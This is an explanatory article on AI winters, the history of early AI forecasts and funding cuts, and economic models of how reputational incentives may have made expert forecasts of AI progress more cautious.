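# AI winters, the fear of hype, and cautious expert forecasts of AI progress

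## The explanation and the history behind it

An AI winter is a period when funding for artificial intelligence (AI) research, and interest in it, fall after the field has disappointed expectations. The term dates from a 1984 conference panel and plays on "nuclear winter". Popular histories count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. During the 2010s and early 2020s, many forecasts, including those from anonymous surveys and scored tournaments, predicted that advances in AI would come later than they did. One explanation is that the winters had left researchers afraid of overestimating progress but not of underestimating it.

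The explanation begins with early researchers, who promised machines they could not build. When funders noticed, they withdrew money. The researchers who lost funding, and the students they trained, came to treat bold predictions as hype that endangers everyone's grants. As a result, researchers lose more standing by predicting an advance too early than by predicting it too late, so they publish conservative forecasts.

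A forecast is "conservative" if it puts a capability too late or gives it too low a probability, judged against either the outcome or the forecaster's own evidence. A forecast that proved too late may still have been a fair reading of everything its author knew, so lateness alone is weak evidence of a penalty for bold forecasts. Earlier steps in the explanation may not hold either. Funding also falls for reasons unrelated to failed promises, and a norm against hype may improve forecasts if the old ones were too bold.

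A penalty could affect the published record through three channels. *Shading* means reporting a more cautious forecast than one believes. *Silence* means declining to publish a forecast because it would look like hype. *Internalised caution* means holding a late forecast sincerely, because of a field's training, its norms or the kind of person who joins it and stays. The channels leave different traces:

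| Channel | Signed and anonymous forecasts | If the penalty disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Shading | The same people give earlier dates when nobody can trace the answer | Forecasts move quickly, without new technical evidence |
| Silence | People who publish say the same in private; people who publish nothing expect earlier dates | New forecasters speak up, and the old ones need not change their minds |
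| Internalised caution | Both are equally late | Little moves until strong evidence or new entrants arrive |

Anonymity is therefore a useful test. If researchers give late dates even when nobody can identify them, neither shading nor silence can fully explain those dates. Internalised caution still could, but it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary mistake. Late forecasts can also be explained without any penalty. Forecasters may have neglected the growth of computing power, doubted that neural networks would keep improving with scale, failed to foresee new training methods, or thought benchmarks were harder than they were. Distinguishing internalised caution from these explanations requires tracing forecasters' beliefs back to the winters, including both what happened in them and what people later thought had happened.

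### The predictions of 1956–1973

The name "artificial intelligence" was first used to win funding for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Muehlhauser (2016) read many early predictions in their original context for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973.

Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. He also expected a computer to write music that critics would accept as having real aesthetic value. Many early researchers considered chess a serious test because they thought that explaining great chess play would explain the core of human intellect, and that a champion program would therefore be most of the way to general intelligence.

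The mathematician I. J. Good kept revising his forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, with a range of roughly 13 to 30. In 1962 he predicted an "explosive development" in science in 1978, once machines could design better machines. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years, which put it 24 years away instead of 16. Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

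These men were not a representative sample. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50, and 42% said more than 50. Muehlhauser also points out that most early AI publications contain no timeline, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write one down. If so, the published record of the 1960s overrepresents optimists, whereas the later reluctance to voice forecasts would underrepresent them.

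### Two famous quotations

Later writers made the record look even bolder. The usual example is Simon's 1960 sentence that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Read alone, it sounds like a forecast of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the main surveys define as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But Simon was writing about the division of labour. He expected people to keep their jobs because they would keep a comparative advantage in work that requires dealing flexibly with rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face services. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant anything like HLMI.

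That reading is probably too mild. Comparative advantage concerns relative cost, so a worker can have a comparative advantage over a machine that is better at every task. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), by the historian of computing Thomas Haigh, quotes another passage from 1960, in which Simon predicted that the technical ability to replace people in every function of an organisation would arrive in "much less than 25 years". Simon was therefore about as bold as his reputation in forecasting what machines would be able to do. The popular quotation leaves out his economic argument that replacing people would not pay everywhere.

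Even careful writers can change a prediction when they restate it. In the 2023 column, Haigh quoted Simon as expecting machines to duplicate the brain's problem-solving and information-handling abilities within a decade. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Haigh paraphrased this as a much stronger prediction of "general-purpose superhuman intelligence" within a decade.

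The other example is weaker evidence because the quotation may be invented. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he said the quotation was made up. Darrach is not a reliable witness. He misspelled the name of Shakey, the Stanford robot at the centre of his article, and gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. He also imagined the robot roaming the moon for months, when by one historian's account it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, recalled that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context.

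Minsky's own account also deserves some suspicion. He remembered sharing the view of John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI project, that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no printed record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981. The 1967 sentence about a generation is genuine, so the field had enough to be embarrassed about even without the *Life* article, though the article is a better cautionary tale.

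### The reports of 1966 and 1973

Machine translation lost its funding first. The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had funded research on it for about a decade. In 1964 their joint coordinating group set up an advisory committee under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee submitted its report, ALPAC (1966), to the president of the National Academy of Sciences.

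The committee concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. Much of its reasoning, as Hutchins (1996) recounts in *ALPAC*, was economic. The committee found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee also compared samples of recent machine output with sentences from a 1954 demonstration, and the older sentences read better. The 1954 system only had to translate a restricted set of sentences, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins thinks the comparison was unfair to systems that had to cope with unprepared text, but it does show how a good demonstration can set a standard that later, more serious work fails to meet.

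By Hutchins's account, substantial American funding stopped for some twenty years, and an interest in machine translation became "something to keep quiet about". This resembles later silence about forecasts, although what people hid was a research interest. As late as 1984, a conference panel debated whether the field might suffer another such report. Hutchins also warns against overstating the first report's effect. Projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued until 1972 and 1975, and Georgetown University's project, which the committee criticised by name, had received no funding since 1963.

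Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, to survey AI. McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* describes the stated purpose as helping the Council decide on grant requests. But Haigh says the Council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) also credits the historian Jon Agar with showing that Lighthill received strong direction about what to find.

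The survey appeared, with comments by other scientists, as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain and nervous system, but he attacked the work that claimed to join them, chiefly the building of robots with general abilities. His technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. As a store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its items grows so fast that methods that succeed on a table-top of coloured blocks fail outside it.

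Lighthill also criticized the field's forecasts. He wrote that publicists had claimed more than most researchers expected, and that the "lamentable failure of such inflated predictions" had added to the researchers' embarrassment. In 1972, respected scientists were still writing to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill conceded that it might be fairer to judge the field by its achievements than by its early hopes, but because of these letters he compared old predictions with performance anyway. According to an overview published with the archived text, the British academic establishment, including funders, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

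In Britain, documents link bold predictions to lost support, even if the Council had its own motives. The American link is weaker. In 1973 Congress barred the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon body that paid for most US work on AI, from funding research without a direct military purpose. Failed forecasts had little to do with the law, which Haigh attributes to worry during the Vietnam War about military influence over universities.

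A further difficulty for the explanation is that the boldest predictors do not seem to have suffered for their predictions. Simon shared the 1975 Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize, eight years after the deadline for his chess prediction had passed. It was laboratories and programmes that lost money. That gives colleagues a motive to police one another, since one person's exaggeration puts everyone's funding at risk, but losing shared funding is not the same as losing personal standing. The history makes the asymmetric penalty plausible but contains no record of it.

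The way people wrote did change. Muehlhauser finds that few experts discussed HLMI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because they had learned from the earlier failure. One collection of 65 individual forecasts contains only three from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. The compilers moved in a particular circle of futurists and may have missed others. The gap is about equally consistent with experts keeping bold forecasts to themselves and with experts having internalised caution. Haigh notes that the dream of human-like intelligence disappeared from textbooks in the same period. The 1977 textbook by Patrick Winston of MIT gave the field's goals as making computers more useful and understanding the principles of intelligence. A student who learned AI from such a book would not have needed to suppress a bold forecast,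 because the course gave them no reason to make one.

This caution was not excessive, since human-level machines did not arrive in the 1980s or by 2000. Researchers had discovered that their central problems were mathematically hard, so it was reasonable in 1975 to forecast a late arrival. The explanation therefore works only if researchers stayed cautious after the conditions that justified their caution had passed.

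### The expert-systems boom and its collapse

The next wave of promises was about expert systems, which are programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. The best-known example, XCON, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into manufacturing configurations. Its first version used 480 rules, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Japan's government announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, and in 1983 the Pentagon's research agency began the Strategic Computing Initiative, with a self-driving military vehicle as one of its test cases. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

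Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was about narrow commercial products, not HLMI, though he admits the evidence is mixed. Those products disappointed because companies that had bought software to replace scarce experts had to hire new experts to maintain it. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own systems, which few other companies could afford. The Pentagon dropped its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money towards numerical processing, partly because of general budget cuts.

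A long slump followed. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s, according to figures in Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). AI held up better in universities than in companies. Haigh found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers, but grants became harder to win, and doctoral students and postdocs had fewer openings. No AI researcher won a Turing Award between 1995 and 2010.

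People also stopped using the name "artificial intelligence". Companies sold rule-based programs as "business logic". Researchers working on neural networks, which learn from examples instead of hand-written rules, called their work machine learning or, later, deep learning. Haigh attributes this partly to the stigma the winter had left on the name and partly to the dominance of rule-based methods in the field's main association, which made neural-network specialists more comfortable elsewhere.

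The people who revived neural networks worked largely outside the old centres at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and they had not made the promises that failed. It is therefore not obvious why those failures should have made them cautious in their forecasts in the 2010s. But they avoided calling their work AI, so the stigma had evidently reached them. Researchers who avoid the term seem unlikely to volunteer a date for human-level AI, although this is only indirect evidence of what they would have predicted.

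### Haigh's revision

Haigh considers the collapse of the late 1980s the only real AI winter. The case for an earlier one rests on the Lighthill report and the American restrictions, and he thinks it draws more on online summaries than on historical scholarship. As a first check, he looked up the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, when the supposed winter should have been at its worst, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by then one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s, according to Google's count.

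Membership figures don't measure funding, since a cheap newsletter subscription could spread while large contracts shrank, and Haigh offers his numbers only as a starting point. But other testimony supports the same conclusion. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called the decade from about 1975 to 1985 its "boomtimes" and held that funding from government and industry stayed up overall. If a winter requires both funding and interest to fall, the field as a whole did not have one in the 1970s, although British AI and American machine translation had bad years.

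Haigh argues that so many people remember an AI winter because any losses fell mostly on a few famous laboratories that had depended on Pentagon contracts. Researchers and graduates of those laboratories went on to give the keynote speeches and write the memoirs and textbooks, so their account of a bad decade could become the history that everyone else learned. Haigh counts seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, and all eight of their authors held degrees from MIT or Stanford.

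The error in that history does little to weaken the explanation of late forecasts, because people protect their reputations based on the past as they remember it. A young researcher in 2005 had no membership figures to consult, only the stories of older colleagues, some of whom had looked for their first jobs during a real slump. By the 2010s, people of that generation were old enough to run departments and review grants.

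The error matters more when the caution is internalised. Muehlhauser began his study because he had encountered the view that AI goes through repeated bouts of hype, so today's projections are probably too optimistic too. Someone who reasons this way is applying a base rate rather than acting out of fear. But the base rate is poor, because the 1980s boom was mainly about products and the 1970s winter may not have happened. That leaves one failed round of predictions about general intelligence, made by a few prominent men whose views were bolder than those of most of the colleagues surveyed in 1972.

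## Models of how reputation changes a forecast

The AI winters gave researchers a reason to discourage one another's bold predictions, but the history does not show how far a worried forecaster would move a date, or in which direction. Economists have modelled how reputation affects people who forecast growth, company earnings and share prices for a living. Most of these models concern shading, which means reporting a forecast that differs from what the forecaster believes. They only partly support the idea that fear of hype makes expert forecasts of AI progress more cautious, because forecasters who want to look competent will distort their reports, but not always towards later dates.

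### When early errors cost more

Suppose a researcher has to name one date for an advance. Each year by which her forecast is too early costs her *a* in reputation, and each year by which it is too late costs her *b*. Let F(t) be the probability she gives to the advance arriving within t years. If she moves her forecast from t to slightly later, she saves at rate *a* in the cases where the advance comes after t and loses at rate *b* in the cases where it comes before. Her expected loss is lowest where the two balance:

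a × [1 − F(t)] = b × F(t)

F(t) = a / (a + b)

Her best report is therefore the a/(a + b) quantile of her own probability distribution. If the two kinds of error are equally bad for her, this is the median.

Suppose a researcher's belief about the waiting time is lognormal, so the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution and the waiting time itself has a long tail of late dates. The median is 20 years and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1. If the penalties for forecasting too early and too late are equal, she reports 20 years. If the penalty for forecasting too early is three times as large, she reports the 75% quantile, about 39 years. If the penalty for forecasting too late is three times as large, she reports the 25% quantile, about 10 years. Three researchers who agree about the evidence but face these different penalties could therefore publish dates up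 to 29 years apart.

The distortion grows with uncertainty. If the standard deviation of the logarithm were 0.5, the 3:1 penalty would move her report only from 20 years to 28. People are usually very uncertain about when human-level AI will arrive, so even a moderate penalty could move the published dates by decades. The forecaster would not have to lie outright, because she could regard "about 40 years" as a safe answer if she thought the advance was three-quarters likely by then.

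But this derivation assumes that the penalties are unequal, which is the point in dispute. The explanation would be stronger if an ordinary wish to look well informed led forecasters to predict later dates even when the penalties were equal.

### Looking well informed

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, model a forecaster who wants the public to think she has good information. She loses no more by erring in one direction than in the other. Everyone shares some public information, the prior, which has mean μ and precision ν (precision is one divided by the variance). The forecaster also has private evidence pointing to a value s, with precision τ. Her honest forecast h is the average of the two, weighted by precision:

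h = [τ / (τ + ν)] × s + [ν / (τ + ν)] × μ

Say the field's shared prior is 40 years, her private evidence points to 10, and the two are equally precise. Her honest forecast is then 25 years. (Waiting times do not follow a normal distribution, as the model assumes, but the arithmetic shows the incentive clearly.)

Even honest forecasts can look timid. If the advance arrives after 10 years, honest forecasters like her will say 25 on average, because each gives the public information its proper weight. Ottaviani and Sørensen remark that the press often mistakes this pattern for herding. Their test is whether a forecaster's errors can be predicted from the forecasts themselves, which is impossible if the forecasts are honest. The test requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and few long-range forecasts of AI have them.

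Now suppose the audience takes forecasters at their word. It hears "25 years", knows the prior is 40, and works out that her private evidence pointed to 10. When the advance arrives, the audience will judge her by how close that evidence came, since everybody had the prior and only the private evidence reveals her ability. But she expects the advance in 25 years, not 10, so she would look best if people thought her evidence had pointed to 25. To give that impression, she reports what an honest person with such evidence would report, which is 32.5 years, halfway between 25 and 40. This squares the weight on private evidence in the formula, reducing it from one half to one quarter.

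Concern for reputation pulls forecasts towards the prior, so it can make them earlier as well as later. A colleague whose evidence points to 70 years expects 55 but reports 47.5.

An audience that understands this will not take 32.5 years at face value. If it corrects for the shading, she has a reason to shade further, and the audience then has to correct again. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour) lets the audience recover her evidence exactly, so forecasts can convey only vaguer information. In their example, forecasters send one of two messages, which here amount to "sooner than people think" and "later than people think". If the prior and the private evidence each have a standard deviation of 20 years, a rational audience takes these to mean 28.7 and 51.3 years. Those estimates are right on average, so the forecasts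 are no longer shaded. But the estimates are imprecise, because "sooner" covers both a researcher whose evidence points to 10 years and one whose evidence points to 35.

This loss of detail does not depend on the example. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in *Professional Advice*, find that experts can credibly convey the direction of their information but not its strength, even with unlimited messages to choose from. Their *Reputational cheap talk* (2006) finds that experts still cannot convey everything they know when they have private information about their own accuracy.

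Shading can persist if the audience is naive and takes forecasts at face value, or if the forecaster cares about accuracy as well as reputation. The assumption of a naive audience probably fits AI better, because journalists and grant reviewers seem unlikely to infer an author's private evidence from a forecast of human-level AI. Shading disappears if the audience commits in advance to judging forecasters only by the size of their errors, because an honest forecast then gives the best expected score.

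Concern for reputation can also make forecasts bolder. Talented forecasters have better private evidence, so they stray further from the prior. A forecaster who knows she is talented may therefore exaggerate her disagreement with the field to show her talent. The prediction of caution holds best for forecasters who are unsure how talented they are.

### Competing to be the best

Some forecasters want to beat the others, so moderate accuracy does them little good. In the same paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen model a contest in which the prize goes to whoever comes closest, and people who are equally close share it. A forecast near the prior is a poor choice because many rivals will have made nearly the same one and would split the prize. Moving a little away from one's honest forecast barely lowers the chance of being right and reduces the number of people to share with.

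With the same numbers as before, a researcher who faces honest rivals would ignore the prior altogether and report 10 years. Once everyone reasons this way, the rivals spread out and the gain from exaggerating shrinks. In equilibrium the weight on private evidence is [√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ] / 2ν, or about 0.62 here instead of the honest 0.5. She reports 21.5 years. This table puts her next to the colleague with evidence for a late date, again with a shared prior of 40 years and standard deviations of 20:

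| Private evidence | Honest forecast | Report to a trusting audience | Reading by a wary audience | Report in a contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 25 | 32.5 | 28.7 | 21.5 |
| 70 years | 55 | 47.5 | 51.3 | 58.5 |

Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, combine the motives of protecting a reputation and winning a forecasting contest. In their model, forecasters shade their forecasts towards the consensus if they care enough about reputation, and exaggerate their differences from it if the contest matters more to them. The two motives cancel out only when they are exactly balanced. Data on economists show exaggeration more often than shading.

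The reputational model roughly fits a researcher applying for a grant, and the contest one who hopes to be remembered for predicting an advance first. The explanation of late AI forecasts requires evidence that the grant applicant's kind of motive dominated among the people who published forecasts, who may have been unusually fond of attention.

### Following earlier forecasts

In the models so far, each forecaster responds to a shared prior, but in others, people respond to what a colleague has already done. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argue that managers can protect their reputations by copying other managers' investments and ignoring their own information.

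In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which. Smart managers receive useful signals and dumb ones receive noise. The labour market judges each manager's ability from both decisions and the outcome. Smart managers tend to make the same mistakes because their signals are correlated. If the two managers disagree, the market suspects that at least one is dumb. If they agree and are both wrong, they may still be smart managers who received the same misleading signal. The second manager therefore follows the first even when her own signal favours the opposite decision.

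Concern for reputation is an appealing explanation for why everyone in a field missed the same thing. A researcher who predicted a late date along with all her colleagues can say that nobody saw the advance coming, but she would have no such excuse if she alone had predicted an early date and the advance failed to arrive.

Ten years later, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment* that herding does not require the correlation Scharfstein and Stein thought essential. Suppose everyone starts out thinking success is 60% likely and each signal is right 70% of the time. The first manager invests, which reveals a good signal and raises the probability of success to 78%. The second manager gets a bad signal, which cancels the good one and returns her estimate to 60%. She still thinks success is more likely than failure, so she expects to look smarter if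 people believe she had a good signal too, and she invests. The cancelling signals leave her indifferent only if the starting probability is exactly 50%, which is what Scharfstein and Stein's assumptions required in the symmetric case. In a long enough line of managers with independent signals, herding eventually begins whatever the starting probability.

People can also herd without caring about reputation, which economists call statistical herding. An investor spending her own money may sensibly copy earlier investors because their choices contain information and her own signal is weaker. In AI forecasting, this would produce sincere late forecasts that resemble internalised caution, even if no forecaster had ever feared sounding foolish.

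### Saying nothing

The forecasters in these models all have to report something, whereas real researchers can decline to publish. The closest formal counterpart to silence is what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, in which a forecaster gives the same message whatever her evidence, so the audience rightly ignores it.

The lognormal example shows why researchers might stay silent. With the same 3:1 penalty, and one unit of loss for each year a forecast is too late, a researcher who reports her median of 20 years has an expected loss of about 58 units. Shading to 39 years lowers it to about 50. This change nearly doubles her date but removes only a seventh of the expected loss, because most of the loss comes from her uncertainty about the date. If the attention and influence she would miss by staying quiet are worth less than 50 units to her, she does better to say nothing. In a field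 with very uncertain dates, silence could therefore be a more common response to a penalty than shading.

It is less clear that silence would make published forecasts later, on average, than what researchers believe. If forecasters are penalized for each year of error, those who expect a late date can be wrong by more years, so they have more reason to keep quiet than those who expect an early one. Silencing the early group in particular requires a penalty for sounding like hype that applies when the forecast is published, before anyone knows whether it is right. Five researchers might expect an advance in 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years. If the two with the earliest dates say nothing, the published average is 40 years and the true average is 30, even though nobody who published has shaded their forecast. If the audience is equally hard on anyone far from the middle, the researchers at 10 and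 50 both drop out and the average stays at 30.

Most researchers publish no forecast because they have never tried to make one, so an outsider cannot tell which silent researchers are withholding early beliefs.

### When nobody will check the forecast

The reputational model assumes that the audience eventually learns the outcome. When an economist forecasts next year's growth, the audience learns the result within months. But a researcher who forecasts human-level AI in 40 years will probably have retired by then, and the people deciding on her next grant can only compare her forecast with what others in the field believe.

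Checking forecasts against outcomes limits shading. Marinovic and colleagues write that forecasters would always report the prior if they cared only about reputation and nobody could observe the outcomes. In the running example, the researcher with evidence for 10 years and the colleague with evidence for 70 would both say 40. An outsider would see a firm consensus, although the two actually expect dates 30 years apart.

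A model by the economists Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole predicts exaggeration instead of conformity. Its managers also face an audience that never sees the outcome, but they know how good their own information is and exaggerate to show it. Conformity seems the better guess for AI timelines, because people learn how well they forecast by finding out when they were wrong, and they have little chance to do that when predictions take decades to resolve.

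Even without a norm against hype, forecasters may risk more embarrassment by predicting an advance too early than too late, because short forecasts are tested sooner. If a researcher predicts an advance within 10 years and it doesn't arrive, her colleagues will probably see the mistake while she is still working. If she predicts it in 50 years, she can be embarrassed during her career only if the advance comes early, and then many other forecasters will have been wrong too.

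These models cover a single round of forecasting, so they leave out how one generation's forecasts influence the next, which matters for the winters. Students learn what their field expects partly from what it publishes. If one generation expects an advance in 25 years but reports 40, the next may start with a sincere prior of 40, and shading would then have become internalised caution.

### A laboratory test

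Outside a laboratory, it is hard to know what a forecaster privately believed. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) avoided this problem in *Looking into Crystal Balls* by supplying the participants' private evidence themselves. The main experiment had 94 participants, who each played either a reporter or an evaluator for 64 rounds.

In each round the computer drew a ball with a coloured shell and a hidden core, each blue or orange. The core stood for the event to forecast, and the reporter saw only the shell. The ball was equally likely to come from an informative urn, where every shell matched its core, or an uninformative one, where the shell gave no clue to the core. Neither player knew which. After the reporter named a colour, the evaluator saw the report and the core and estimated the probability that the urn was informative. Reporters earned more when that estimate was high, and evaluators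 earned more when it was accurate.

Each urn held more blue cores than orange, six to four in half of the rounds and eight to two in the other half. A reporter who saw a blue shell had to say blue. The reporter decided beforehand whether to report an orange shell truthfully or claim it was blue.

When six in ten cores are blue, a core in an orange shell is twice as likely to be orange as blue, so reporters do best by being honest if the evaluator trusts them. In another equilibrium, evaluators do not trust reporters, and reporters lie. When eight in ten cores are blue, a core in an orange shell is still 57% likely to be blue, and a reporter who sees an orange shell gains by claiming blue whatever the evaluator believes.

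Once reporters had experience of the game, they chose the honest plan 49% of the time with six blue cores and 37% with eight. The change is statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but only 15% of reporters switched in the way the theory predicts. About 41% lied most of the time in both conditions. Reputation made misreporting common, but about 30% of reporters were mostly honest in both conditions, even where lying paid better.

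When a reporter said blue and the core turned out to be orange, the evaluators put the chance of an informative urn at 35% on average with six blue cores and 30% with eight. Given how often reporters actually lied, the correct figures were 40% and 44%. The evaluators therefore judged wrong reports most harshly in the eight-core condition, where a wrong report was the weakest evidence that the reporter was poorly informed.

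Meloso and colleagues also had 47 new reporters play against computerised evaluators programmed to treat every report as honest. Honest plans became 17 percentage points more common with six blue cores, where honesty could benefit the reporter, and hardly changed with eight. Another 48 reporters faced computerised evaluators programmed to start with no assumption about honesty and learn from experience. These reporters behaved much like those who had faced people.

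This experiment is good evidence that people will suppress evidence against the prevailing view in order to look informed, but it is weaker evidence about AI researchers. Participants saw the outcome within minutes, and the rules let them lie only in favour of the more likely colour, so the experiment could not show whether some would have preferred to exaggerate. It also did not penalise one kind of error more than another.

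### What makes the forecasts late

In the earlier example, the field expects an advance in 40 years and the researcher's private evidence points to 10. She honestly expects it in 25 but tells a trusting audience 32.5. If the field instead expects the advance in 10 years and her evidence points to 40, she still honestly expects it in 25 but reports 17.5. The same wish to look well informed moves her forecast later in a cautious field and earlier in an excited one, such as the circle around Simon and Minsky in the 1960s or, possibly, parts of AI after 2022.

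Reputation therefore produces late forecasts only if the shared prior is late compared with what researchers privately know, or if errors in one direction are penalized more than errors in the other. In the basic model of Marinovic and colleagues, forecasts are unbiased on average, and a systematic bias appears only when the audience rewards errors in one direction. The bias is then larger for forecasters with more precise information, which would make it harder to correct a field's timidity by consulting its best-informed members.

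The AI winters could have given researchers a late prior to shade their forecasts towards, or a particular fear of predicting too early. If researchers were shading towards a late prior, signed forecasts would be closer together than private beliefs, and those who privately expected very late dates would report earlier ones. If they feared predicting too early, everyone would report later dates than they believed, including the sceptics. Comparing signed and anonymous answers from the same people could distinguish these effects, provided the anonymous answers are candid. Marinovic and colleagues warn that they may not be, since economic forecasters often seem to give anonymous surveys the same numbers they have already prepared for publication.

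## What AI researchers wrote about prediction, 1973–2021

AI researchers repeatedly told one another that they were afraid of making the same mistakes as their predecessors. From the mid-1970s they warned colleagues against overclaiming, and later many of them stopped using the field's name. It is harder to show that this fear changed any forecasts, because most of the warnings are about products and existing programs, and hardly any mention a date for human-level AI.

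### Warnings against overclaiming

Drew McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) opens with the remark that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". McDermott wrote that researchers met this charge with a show of scientific dignity but were privately proud of exploring weird ideas, which he thought was the only way to make progress. Researchers who present their work differently in public and in private could easily do the same with their forecasts. But McDermott was writing about strange research ideas, and researchers can hide those without hiding when they expect AI to reach a given milestone.

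In a 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, Patrick Winston of MIT said that when money for AI was scarce, he and other researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He worried that the new fad for expert systems would raise romantic hopes and end in disappointment again. His account complicates the explanation of late forecasts, which assumes that researchers promise less after losing funding. Winston remembered them promising more, presumably because a bold proposal beats a modest one. Both effects can operate at once, since each applicant gains by exaggerating even if the whole field suffers for it later.

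At the 1984 annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), researchers discussed how to restrain exaggeration about AI. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985). McDermott, who moderated, described "deep unease" among researchers with more than about four years in the field. In his worst case, the Pentagon's autonomous vehicles would fail within five years, Japan's Fifth Generation project would achieve nothing, and every start-up would close. Nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, and everyone would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were already calling this an "AI winter". He thought even a milder version was unlikely, but he wanted to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

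The panellists disagreed about whether disappointment with AI would reduce its funding. Roger Schank of Yale thought the press was irrelevant and big business was the danger. Large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people with little training in the subject. When those groups failed, he expected company presidents to complain to the Defense Department's leaders. Ron Ohlander, who represented the Pentagon's research agency, also expected many failures, but he thought a few key successes would sustain government funding.

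John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had built the expert system XCON, went through four kinds of false expectation and could not see why any of them would make funders withdraw. He argued that someone who hoped for a marvel and received a useful program would still be better off than before. He also found that people who talked to him about a particular job they wanted done tended to expect less of AI than he did. The slump that followed made his view look complacent and gave anyone who remembered the debate a reason to side with the worriers next time.

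Schank came closest to making a personal forecast. Ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience, adding that fifty years might not be enough. He was working at Yale and running a software company at the time, so his failed promise had evidently not ruined him. A famous researcher can admit such a failure with less risk than a doctoral student can. Still, Charniak's private warning shows how colleagues could pass on a norm against overpromising before a forecast fails.

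Daniel Crevier wrote in a 1993 history of AI, quoted by Muehlhauser, that older researchers realised during the 1970s that they had expected progress far too soon. When the field boomed again in the early 1980s, some of them cautioned younger colleagues against overclaiming. But according to *Machinery of the Mind*, a book about the field, people at a 1984 convention often said that artificial intelligence had "finally come of age", as one company's brochure put it.

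The warnings were almost all about promising too much. The exception was Schank, who complained at the panel that expectations were too low, but he meant that researchers had forgotten they were there to do science. Researchers would give such one-sided warnings if they were punished more for overpromising than for underpromising, but also if they just wanted to be accurate in a field whose famous errors had all been too optimistic.

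### Dropping the name

McDermott's half-joking prediction about renamed projects came true after the boom collapsed. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) recalls that when she finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised not to use the term "artificial intelligence" on job applications. Her story concerns one person's prospects, whereas most evidence from the winters concerns laboratories and programmes. Mitchell also writes that people in machine learning were often quick to distinguish their work from the discredited field of AI.

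AI's bad reputation lasted even as the technology improved. In October 2005, five robot vehicles completed a 132-mile course through the Nevada desert. John Markoff's *New York Times* report on the event, *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* (2005), still introduced AI as a field that "for decades has overpromised and underdelivered". Some researchers were by then talking of an AI spring, but many machine learning specialists still kept their distance from the field. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited them onto its programme committee and few accepted, as Haigh recounts in *Communications of the ACM*.

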